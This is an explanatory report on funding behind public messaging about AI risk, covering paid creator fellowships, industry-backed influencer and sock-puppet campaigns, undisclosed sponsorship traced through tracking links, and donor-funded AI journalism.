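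The Frame Fellowship, which brought about a dozen experienced creators together for eight weeks, required at least 60% of what they published in that time to be about AI's effects on society. The fellows included former climate activists and a creator who had recently moved over from BookTok, TikTok's book community. Workplace automation counted as well as catastrophe, so Janet Oganah, who covers AI and jobs, could take part without mentioning extinction. Content arguing that the danger is overstated would presumably have counted too, though it would be odd for a fellow to make it after two months among people who believe in the danger, ending with a panel on how to talk to the public about AI catastrophe. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety when they arrived, so the programme had more influence over them than it would have had over someone like Miles.

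Mox had planned a bigger programme, with twenty paid fellows working full time for three months. A newer residency, Plz Don't Kill Us, asks more of creators and gives them less. Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*, a post on a marketing company's blog, says it offers up to 100 creators free housing and food if they post short videos about AI existential risk every day. The singer Grimes and Eliezer Yudkowsky are mentors. A resident who came to doubt the extinction argument partway through might lose their housing. Free housing and food are also easier to leave out of a caption than a sponsor's fee, because they aren't payment for any particular post.

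### Paying ordinary people

The largest reported sum went to Protect What's Human, a campaign with few famous people that the Future of Life Institute announced on 9 February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026; roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?") gives the fullest account of it. Huxiu is a Chinese business site, and the essay first appeared on a WeChat account. It is hostile to paid persuasion on both sides of the AI debate. The essay's figures and description of the payments are second-hand and need more caution than the institute's own statements about the accelerator.

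By this account, the first round of money went to Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute spent $1.2 million in North Carolina alone on local television, streaming services and social media, as much as the accelerator would cost in a year. Two of the advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children on bicycles, a young man with a guitar, a farmer and a carpenter, and almost no technology. That choice fits research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The group found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. As with SciShow, the message to the audience is gentler than the funder's own concerns.

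A public relations firm called People First also runs a page for the campaign to recruit creators. The firm is looking for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, regardless of how many followers they have. Recruits write a post within a common framework, revise it, publish it and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. If Huxiu is right about the revisions, the campaign can influence the wording before posts are published.

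Huxiu does not report whether these posts carry a label. The label matters a great deal here because a teacher's post works by seeming to show what teachers think, and a fee undermines that in a way it does not for a science presenter. Making an organised, paid campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people is called astroturfing, and it can happen even when every participant believes what they are saying. A clear statement of who paid would mostly solve this problem. The television advertisements are less of a concern because the institute announced the campaign publicly.

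Huxiu also objects to the role of Megan Garcia, whom the institute quoted in its announcement. Her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The essay accepts that her grief is genuine and does not allege that anyone paid her. She had sued AI companies and testified in Congress, so she had reason to support such a campaign without a fee.

The Center for AI Safety also seems to be preparing to work through creators. Huxiu reports that in June 2026 the center advertised for a social media manager, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, to contact creators and people who cut long videos into clips, and to "build the amplifier network". Huxiu gives no example of the center paying a creator.

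### The offer Sabine Hossenfelder refused

On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a large following on YouTube, published a video about being offered money to tell her viewers that AI will kill us. She had turned the offer down. According to Huxiu, she said that people pay for both doom and optimism about AI, that they prepare scripts and arguments in advance, and that most of these deals never become public.

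Accounts of the offer differ. In Huxiu's version, it came from a lobbying firm that would not say who was behind it. The firm had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how frightened Hossenfelder should look, and left her little room to change anything. Physics blogger Matt von Hippel gives a much milder account in *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (4gravitons, 2026). He says effective altruists give YouTubers grants for educational content about the risks of AI, and "apparently" contacted her.

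The two versions could both be partly true, if a firm was acting for donors in the movement. But von Hippel linked to Hossenfelder's video and still called the pitch "totally reasonable for other YouTubers". He probably would not have said that about a contract that prescribed her facial expressions, which suggests that Huxiu exaggerated how fixed the script was. However, he was making a general point and did not discuss the terms. Neither of them names the organisation that made the offer. It is safe to say that someone offered Hossenfelder money to warn about AI and that she refused, but who was paying and how much control they wanted are still in doubt.

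Von Hippel thought the offer was a mistake because of the kind of communicator Hossenfelder is. He distinguishes truth-tellers, who teach what others have found out, from truth-seekers, whom people follow for their own judgement. *Sesame Street* teaches what is already known, so nobody minds that foundations and government departments pay for it in the hope of changing children's minds. A journalist who took money on the same terms would have a problem. Hossenfelder is closer to the journalist. Her followers want her verdict on ideas, and some pay her directly for it, so a sponsor who bought that verdict would be taking something those followers had already paid for.

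This explains well why the same offer could be harmless to one creator and damaging to another, but it is less helpful for AI risk. Von Hippel says people trust a paid educator's judgement partly because the topics aren't new. The alphabet is settled, but expert estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from roughly zero to 99%. A grant to explain how engineers train a language model would fit his comparison. An educator who took a grant to explain that AI may well kill everyone would be taking a side in a live dispute, as truth-seekers do.

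SciShow is hard to place under this distinction. It is one of YouTube's clearest examples of an educational channel, so by that standard ControlAI's money should have been unobjectionable. But the episode ended by directing viewers to a political campaign, which *Sesame Street* doesn't do. Von Hippel concedes that on YouTube "it's not always obvious which is which", and a channel can also switch from one to the other within a single video.

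He also recalls that everyone at his elementary school learned the recorder because a wealthy donor had given the school recorders. Nobody deceived the children, and the donor didn't interfere with the teaching, but the donor still decided that they would learn the recorder. Grants to educators could have a similar effect on what the public hears about AI. If thirty honest creators make accurate films about losing control of AI, and nobody pays for as many about biased algorithms, viewers will get a lopsided picture. Disclosing the funding on each film would help only a little, because the imbalance is in the whole collection.

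### How many payments were disclosed

The known cases neither confirm nor refute Hossenfelder's remark that most deals stay hidden. Only two paid videos about AI risk, the Rational Animations cartoon and the SciShow episode, are documented well enough to check for disclosure. Viewers of both could learn that ControlAI was involved, so both deals were disclosed if disclosure means naming the payer. However, the cartoon did not reveal the shared authorship, and neither video listed ControlAI's own donors.

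It looks much less impressive beside the other known arrangements. The accelerator's 30 projects and the dozen or so Frame fellows bring the total to more than forty, and published accounts do not record what those creators told their followers. Some may well have disclosed the payments. Any such count is also biased because it leaves out creators who successfully hide payments.

On the industry side, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found a series of campaigns in which most posts had no label. The safety groups' record looks better by comparison, but it still has gaps. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) defends people who warn about AI against the charge of running a bought influence campaign. But he accepts that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread the message, and that "any powerful interest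 group deserves skepticism".

### What funders think they are buying

ControlAI says it pays creators to raise awareness. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan for approaching lawmakers and institutions, argues that most members of the public and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that other organisations act as if the difficulty were persuading people, and so worry too much about looking respectable. If he is right, a campaign needs to reach as many people as possible and speak plainly. Advocates have accordingly approached very large channels, including the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers. But ordinary advertisements would also raise awareness, so paying presenters whom viewers already like suggests that persuasion matters too, unless presenters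 are also cheaper than advertisements.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out whether they are. In 2025 they compared AI safety channels by how much useful viewing a dollar buys. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the adjusted minutes by the cost gives adjusted minutes per dollar. The cost includes the makers' time, even if unpaid, minus any income from advertising or sponsors. The share watched is about a third unless a creator supplied better data.

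The last three factors are judgements. A random person has an audience score of 1, and more influential viewers score higher. Abramovitch suggests that a video seen only by the president of the United States might score a billion. Fidelity is measured relative to Robert Miles, whose average video scores 1. Alignment with the scorer's values runs from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause, and −1 to one calling for AI to be developed as fast as possible. The formula therefore measures what a video is worth to a funder with particular aims, so a balanced video could easily score lower than a one-sided one.

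Good channels got roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch compared this with other ways to buy attention. A dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing when spent promoting an existing video on YouTube, and would buy 10 if used to pay people the world's average wage to watch. A Super Bowl advertisement also gets about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if American viewers count triple.

Those comparisons flatter the channels. The 150 to 300 minutes already include the audience scores, while the 8 and the 10 are plain minutes. Miles's channel shows how much difference this makes. Abramovitch estimated that it had cost $1 million over ten years and earned 31.6 million minutes of viewing, which is 31.6 minutes per dollar, about four times as good as paid promotion. Miles then gets 12 for his audience, as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the version of the study with readers'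 comments, reveals. His fidelity is 1 by definition. With full marks for alignment as well, the result is

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Most of the apparent advantage comes from the audience score of 12. With Rational Animations' audience score of 4, the same videos would come out at 126.

The reasons for that 12 show that funders also hope to recruit researchers. All of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked had named Miles first, and three told him they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. But he had met about 46 of them around Mox or at a regular social evening called Taco Tuesday, and he acknowledges that this tilts the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. He would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, and he points out that the trading firm Jane Street pays well to advertise on small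 mathematics channels for similar reasons. That preference makes sense for recruiting researchers, but the property developer is just as valuable as the student to a group that wants voters to demand a ban.

Luck matters at least as much as the scores. The AI in Context video about AI 2027 cost about $126,000, including $75,200 for staff time. By the end of 2025 it had 8.9 million views of around ten minutes each, or about 700 plain minutes per dollar, far more than any advertisement. The team had expected 50,000 views at most. At that number, each dollar would have bought only about four minutes, half of what a dollar of YouTube promotion buys. An average over well-known channels leaves out most of the ones that failed.

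Creators disputed the data as well. The maker of The Inside View, which posts interviews and short clips about AI safety, complained that the study gave his TikTok clips 18 adjusted minutes per dollar when he calculated 389. He put the cost at $8,000 because he had been paid $2,000 a week for four weeks. Abramovitch preferred $26,000, which included the unpaid weeks, because otherwise a creator could look efficient just by not taking a salary. That reasoning is fair, but it explains only part of the gap, because the study had also underestimated the viewing time by a factor of about ten. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

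The study measures the cost of a minute of viewing and counts every minute the same, whether the viewer ends up convinced, bored or annoyed. It assumes that attention does some good, which even perfect data on cost and viewing time would not show.

Abramovitch and Chen also have a stake in the results. Chen works at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, where AI safety videos have been among the most popular, and Abramovitch is one of the people who distribute its money. The Inside View's clips were a Manifund project, so they were partly grading the platform's own grants. Chen discloses all this in his introduction and adds that they might do more of the same, "eg running a content creator fellowship out of Mox". Mox later advertised that fellowship with its figure of 120 minutes per dollar. Their stake did not push every number up, since The Inside View scored low, and Abramovitch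 says he finds much of the movement's spending wasteful. He and Chen published their spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own weights, and he advised against moving large amounts of money based on it.

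## Who pays creators to promote AI or attack the warnings?

Technology investors and executives who oppose strict regulation of AI also pay to persuade the public, but their money usually reaches creators through several intermediaries. Donors give to a super PAC, the super PAC funds a nonprofit, the nonprofit hires a marketing agency, and the agency offers a fee to someone with a following on TikTok or X. Viewers would have to trace all four steps to learn whose message they were hearing.

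### Build American AI

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans fund, launched in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later it was setting up an offshoot, Build American AI, to run advertisements about policy rather than candidates. The main aim is federal regulation of AI in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Build American AI is a "dark money" nonprofit, meaning it need not name its donors. But super PACs must report their spending, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traces $500,000 that Leading the Future had given it by the end of 2025. It is not known whether any AI company or executive also gave directly.

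In April 2026 the marketing agency SM4 began offering lifestyle creators money on the group's behalf. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, received an offer and exposed the campaign in WIRED the following month. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is a critic of OpenAI, quotes her report at length. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the goal was to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

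The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a summary of the WIRED investigation. In the first, creators worked praise for American AI into their usual posts about family routines or productivity. In one post, a woman stood in front of an American flag and talked about how AI helped her in daily life. In the second phase, the agencies wanted creators to describe China as a danger to jobs, data privacy and national security. They suggested scripts and proposed that creators deliver the message while cooking or looking after children. One sample script ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!", according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter post that also draws on WIRED.

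According to the same post, the agency chose creators with "left-of-center" audiences, mainly women who post about lifestyle and family. These viewers were probably among the least likely to accept the message from a technology investor or a Republican politician. The scripts also had creators speak in the first person about their own lives. Viewers of the Rational Animations cartoon that ControlAI helped write heard a narrator make an argument and could judge it as one. But a mother who says she is on "Team USA" seems to be giving her own opinion, and her followers have no reason to suspect that an agency drafted it.

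*The Influence Machine* says creators did not disclose the funding, while IBTimes UK says some of the first-phase posts carried an advertising label but did not always make clear who was paying. Both can be true, since a creator can write "ad" without naming Build American AI. A viewer would then know that the post was paid for but would probably assume that it was advertising an app.

AI companies also pay creators to advertise their apps, which differs from paid advocacy. A company that sponsors a video about its chatbot wants viewers to use the chatbot, and they can try it and judge whether the creator exaggerated. The company also usually wants its name in the video because it is promoting its brand. Build American AI had no product, and wanted viewers to hold an opinion about national policy that they could not test for themselves. The two kinds of payment can still overlap. A creator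 who earns a steady income from an AI company has a reason to avoid frightening viewers about AI, even if no contract mentions the subject. Praise for American AI in general also helps both the companies' sales and their case against regulation, so the first phase of the campaign partly served as product advertising.

Some creators refused the offer. They disliked the emphasis on China and did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

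Build American AI also paid to find supporters. It has publicised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer calculated from Google and Meta data that the advertisements used to collect the names cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar a name. Most of the people on the list are probably real, but nobody knows how many share the group's aims. Some advertisements included the words "Congress must act now", which someone who wanted strict regulation could have signed. The group, however, drafted a letter for supporters to send, in which they ask legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

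Other work for the group involved deception. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them, and once answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Build American AI later admitted that an outside vendor was behind sock puppet accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. Leading the Future had given a similar explanation a few weeks earlier, when Johnston caught a contractor using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. It said a vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had ended the contract. Such explanations are hard to disprove when every job passes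 through an agency, but an organisation that hires vendors to influence the public is responsible for checking what they do, especially after a first scandal.

### How close is OpenAI to the campaign?

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". On 1 June, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI added that it had never given to a super PAC, that Greg and Anna Brockman had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations". It also criticised astroturfing.

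Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had given a different account a month earlier. In text messages that appear in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he wrote that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Asked who made the decisions, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with the two men who run Leading the Future. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

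Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, whose family had given $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. That would fit every denial, because the money would have reached Build American AI through the super PAC. It would not so easily explain his remark that corporate funders had a say. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also advised on setting up the network, though OpenAI says he has no current role. After OpenAI endorsed a fairly strong Illinois bill on AI safety, Build American AI endorsed it too. Another group opposed the bill; it was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Leading the Future's other main donors. The timing suggests that OpenAI's views influence the network, but OpenAI and the network could also have been reacting to the same change in public opinion. There is good evidence that one OpenAI executive helped create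 the organisation behind the influencer campaign and another helped fund it, but no public evidence that OpenAI paid for the videos or approved the scripts.

### How links exposed Urban Legend's network

Build American AI appeared again in November 2026, this time in connection with right-wing influencers. Philip Dowdell, writing for Model Republic, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI over more than a year. He found at least two dozen campaigns, counting each promoted web address as one, and concluded that the marketing firm Urban Legend had run them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

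Dowdell's main evidence was the route that a reader's browser took after a click. An influencer would post a shortened bit.ly link to an article. The link usually sent the browser first to an address at mycreator.studio, which carried one code for the influencer and another for the campaign, and then on to the article, too quickly for the reader to notice. This detour allows a firm to count the clicks each influencer delivers and pay accordingly. Many websites track clicks, but normally the site that a reader visits does the counting, and here an intermediary did. Dowdell searched for posts whose links took this detour and found more than 8,000, most of them for campaigns unrelated to AI.

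He then had to show who owned mycreator.studio, the site the links passed through. In 2022, WIRED had identified exc.to as an address Urban Legend used for its campaigns, and a creator who confirmed working for the firm had posted exc.to links. Those links also passed through mycreator.studio. Many of the newer links ended at pages whose web addresses contained "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none listed another firm without also listing Urban Legend. An archived copy of the firm's software from December 2023 included terms under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. Kaya Jones, an influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links, also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer" with a referral link to Urban Legend.

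Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the links belonged to Urban Legend and that the people posting them had signed up with it. The evidence for payment is good but less direct. Nobody has published receipts, and under terms like these an influencer whose followers did not click might have earned nothing from a post. The evidence is weakest on the clients, because a click can show which firm counted it but not who hired that firm. Several campaigns helped the chipmaker Nvidia by defending the sale of its chips to China, sharing an interview with its longtime leader Jensen Huang, or promoting its letter on open AI models. But the Trump administration also supported the chip sales, as did others with their own reasons to pay, so it is still unknown who paid the influencers.

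One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, which makes that client easier to identify. Most other posts gave no hint of sponsorship. Some campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI. The influencers had promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel. The group would have an obvious reason to pay for that, but someone else who liked the articles could have promoted them.

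Some of the articles also appear to have been paid for. Trending Politics, a conservative news site, had filed four of the five pieces in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorials, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours. A reader could see someone they follow recommend what looked like independent reporting, when both the recommendation and the article were probably paid for.

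The campaigns served different interests. One of the most common themes was that OpenAI and Anthropic were "woke", although a nonprofit tied to OpenAI's president also ran a campaign. Three of the promoted articles were cautionary or pro-safety about AI. Urban Legend has run conflicting campaigns on other subjects, and it seems to have worked for different sides here too. If its other AI campaigns were paid, somebody presumably paid to promote those three articles as well, so the industry's side is probably not the only one making undisclosed payments on X.

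In *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, Model Republic also reported that month on fake accounts that it traced to an Israeli influence operation. The accounts praised Nvidia and attacked lawmakers who wanted to restrict chip exports. They represented invented people rather than paid creators, and their existence does not show that Urban Legend's clients were involved.

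### The backlash of September 2026

Most of this evidence comes from Model Republic, whose publisher, The Midas Project, wants AI companies under tighter control. The Midas Project's donors matter for the same reason that ControlAI's do. But Dowdell made his data public, so readers who distrust the publisher can follow the links themselves. Johnston's study of the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic depends more on the analyst's judgement.

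Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Within days, many accounts on X were attacking the people and groups who gave such warnings. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were spreading these attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated for some time, and each became much more common after the resignation.

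Much of the posting came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. Johnston names Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and Innovation Council Action, along with the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to both the White House and Innovation Council Action. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration joined in, casting effective altruists as the enemy. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

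Johnston concludes that the charge of running an influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. His data support only the weaker claim that organisations with a stake in the outcome posted a great deal and amplified one another. He searched for the attacks and then looked at who was making them, so he could not measure the industry's share of everything people said about Coxon. One would also expect a sudden rise after big news without any coordination, since supporters of AI safety were posting more at the same time. When Leading the Future attacks its opponents from its own account, everyone can see who is speaking, unlike with a $5,000 video that names no sponsor.

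He also acknowledged that critics with no known industry ties posted heavily. They included Brian Roemmele, the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson, who regards safety fears as industry hype. This means some of the hostility already existed for the industry to amplify, without having to pay for it.

### The case for answering back

The people who fund these campaigns have a reasonable argument that they are responding to a better-organised campaign of alarm. Safety groups did start funding creators earlier. The Future of Life Institute was already funding videos in 2025, while the earliest documented offers from Build American AI date from April 2026. If one side pays for thirty projects about the dangers of AI, the other can fairly say that the public deserves to hear about the benefits and about the consequences of falling behind China. The point about China is directly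 relevant to proposals for a pause, because a country that stopped alone might hand the lead to a rival.

On the industry's side, Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*, though much of that is for elections. Its opponents also have a wealthy backer, Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit linked to Public First from spending its donation on elections, which leaves the money free for issue campaigns like Build American AI's. The Public First nonprofit presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but Transformer points out that its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, itself a technology company worth $380 billion.

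Being outnumbered would also justify replying more, but not concealing who paid for the reply. A creator could say "Build American AI paid me to make the case for American AI" and then make that case. The group's preference for kitchen videos suggests that it thought the message would work better if people did not recognise it as a reply from the industry.

### Comparing the two sides

The safety groups' best-known deals fund long videos by people who explain things for a living, often supporting a channel for months. The industry's campaigns have bought short posts from people whose followers trust them on family life or conservative politics, and have paid by the video or apparently by the click. If Huxiu's account is right, one exception is the Future of Life Institute's campaign, which has also recruited teachers and parents to write posts for a fee, close to what SM4 was doing. No one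 has published evidence that safety groups have run fake accounts as Build American AI's vendor did.

The industry's known record on disclosure is worse. Most of the Urban Legend posts had no label, while ControlAI's two well-documented videos named their sponsor. But two videos are too few to show how often safety groups disclose sponsorship, and the posts that Dowdell could trace do not show how often the industry does.

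The way investigators found the cases also biases the comparison. They found Urban Legend's network because paying by the click requires a tracked link, which outsiders can trace. A grant to a YouTuber doesn't need one, so if neither the funder nor the creator mentions the grant, Dowdell's method would never find it. Several safety funders do list their grants in public databases.

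## How do journalists cover AI risk, and who funds them?

Journalists uncovered most of the industry payments described so far. Donors who support AI safety groups also pay some of the journalists who cover AI, and AI companies give newsrooms money too. Either funding source could affect how often readers hear about extinction, which so far is not very often.

### How much coverage there is, and of what

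For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a finance researcher searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those with at least one word for AI and one word for risk, such as "threat" or "fear". Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most steeply after 2022. But the two words need not be related, so an article about an AI company in a risky market would count. The researcher sorted the articles into 18 recurring topics and read the 20 most typical of each. In four topics, three or fewer of the 20 discussed harm from AI. The 7.70% is therefore better evidence that AI is now common in business news than that warnings about AI are common.

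In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) in mainstream online media around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. There were fewer than 1,000 a month in 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023, but by March 2025 the number had nearly halved. The peaks mostly followed new products and political decisions about regulation. One peak came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so advocates may have contributed to it.

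The tone was mostly positive, and software rated less than 30% of the articles as negative. Many of the positive articles covered investments and prizes for start-ups, so this result mainly reflects how business reporters write. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues mention extinction only when they describe "unverified sources", which officials or fact-checkers had flagged as possibly spreading false information. The example they link to, however, is an article in The Nation, a long-established American magazine.

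*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) has the best figure for how often extinction comes up in news coverage of AI. It collected 42,853 articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries and used a language model to find 16,312 that reported one or more kinds of harm.

| Harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
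| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control over AI | 7.24% |
| Environmental damage | 1.86% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of the AI articles the researchers collected. The figure is rough because the model was not very accurate at sorting harms into categories, and paywalls kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had found. But the Wall Street Journal study also suggests that existential risk gets little coverage. It matched the recurring topics to a standard list of AI risks, and none fit the category for unsafe AI systems, although the newspaper had run articles such as "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". In 2024 and 2025, the largest peaks in coverage of social and environmental harm came from stories about the electricity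 and water that data centres use.

An outlet's political leaning makes some difference to how it covers AI risk. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 12,385 articles about harms from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. When American outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, right-wing ones tended to stress extinction and loss of control, while left-wing ones stressed unreliability. This is a little surprising because many accounts on the American right attacked "doomers" in 2026. But the sample ended before Donald Trump returned to office, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets.

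### Whose voices readers hear

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, 61% worked in the industry and 3.5% worked for civil society organisations. The reporters called industry people "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat does not give the number of articles, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentages are.

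Industry voices were already prominent before ChatGPT. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British news in which 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. Comparing this 33% with Barakat's 67% does not show that industry's share doubled, because the British study counted each source once and Barakat looked at a single newspaper.

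Industry sources often sound reassuring, but they may not on extinction. The heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so a reporter who relies on them will hear some alarming forecasts along with the sales talk. Critics who focus on present harms, such as the researchers at DAIR, have more reason to complain about reporters' reliance on industry sources than people who worry about extinction do.

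### What headlines did to one sentence

In a public statement, the Center for AI Safety called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times headlined its report "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the BBC used "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". CNN (2023) wrote in its media newsletter that technologists and academics "keep smashing the red panic button".

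Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, signed the statement and was surprised by the headlines. Two days after the statement came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

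Neither newspaper headline misquotes the statement, which contains the words "risk of extinction", and "could lead to" is a fair paraphrase of "risk". But the editors left out the comparison and the request, the parts Schneier had cared about, so a sentence about priorities sounds like a forecast. Schneier also misread the statement somewhat, since reducing a risk of extinction can only be a priority if that risk exists. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

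The center had made such misunderstandings likely by keeping its statement so short. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was only 22 words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks said the center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Its brevity left reporters little to put in a headline except its most frightening word. Popular Science's headline instead suggested that the warning was hype.

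Schneier's case shows that someone could sign without believing in the danger at all, so the signature counts that campaigners cite may include other people who didn't believe in it. His case does not show how the other signatories understood the sentence. He quotes Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who guessed that most of them believed runaway AI was still a long way off.

### Donors who pay for reporting on AI

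The best-known philanthropic programme is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022 and pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms, usually for a year. Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News have taken Tarbell fellows. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and some family foundations among Tarbell's donors, but gives no amounts.

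The same directory lists Transformer, which investigated Build American AI's funding, as a Tarbell project. Transformer has published some of the best reporting on the industry's hidden money, but it also has wealthy backers. Readers can check its evidence against filings and advertising data.

Tarbell has rules to protect its fellows' independence. Editors at the host newsroom supervise the fellows, and Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". The Washington Examiner's critical report *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also quotes Tarbell's promise to choose applicants for their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment".

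These rules were criticised in late 2025, after a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, had helped fund Tarbell. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI would not comment, but its allies argue that newsrooms are accepting free labour from people promoting an ideology. Crosson replied that it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

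Crosson has a point, because OpenAI's complaint, as Tani describes it, was about the funding and not about any error. But NBC should have told readers from the start that one of the story's subjects helped pay for the fellowship. A firewall cannot remove all influence. As with grants to YouTubers, donors affect which subjects get covered, because a newsroom gets an extra reporter on AI rather than on housing or schools. A young reporter may also hope for another job in the same field when the year ends.

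Tani wrote that fellows had produced real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should think carefully about hosting them at a time when few people trust the media. Semafor, where he works, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

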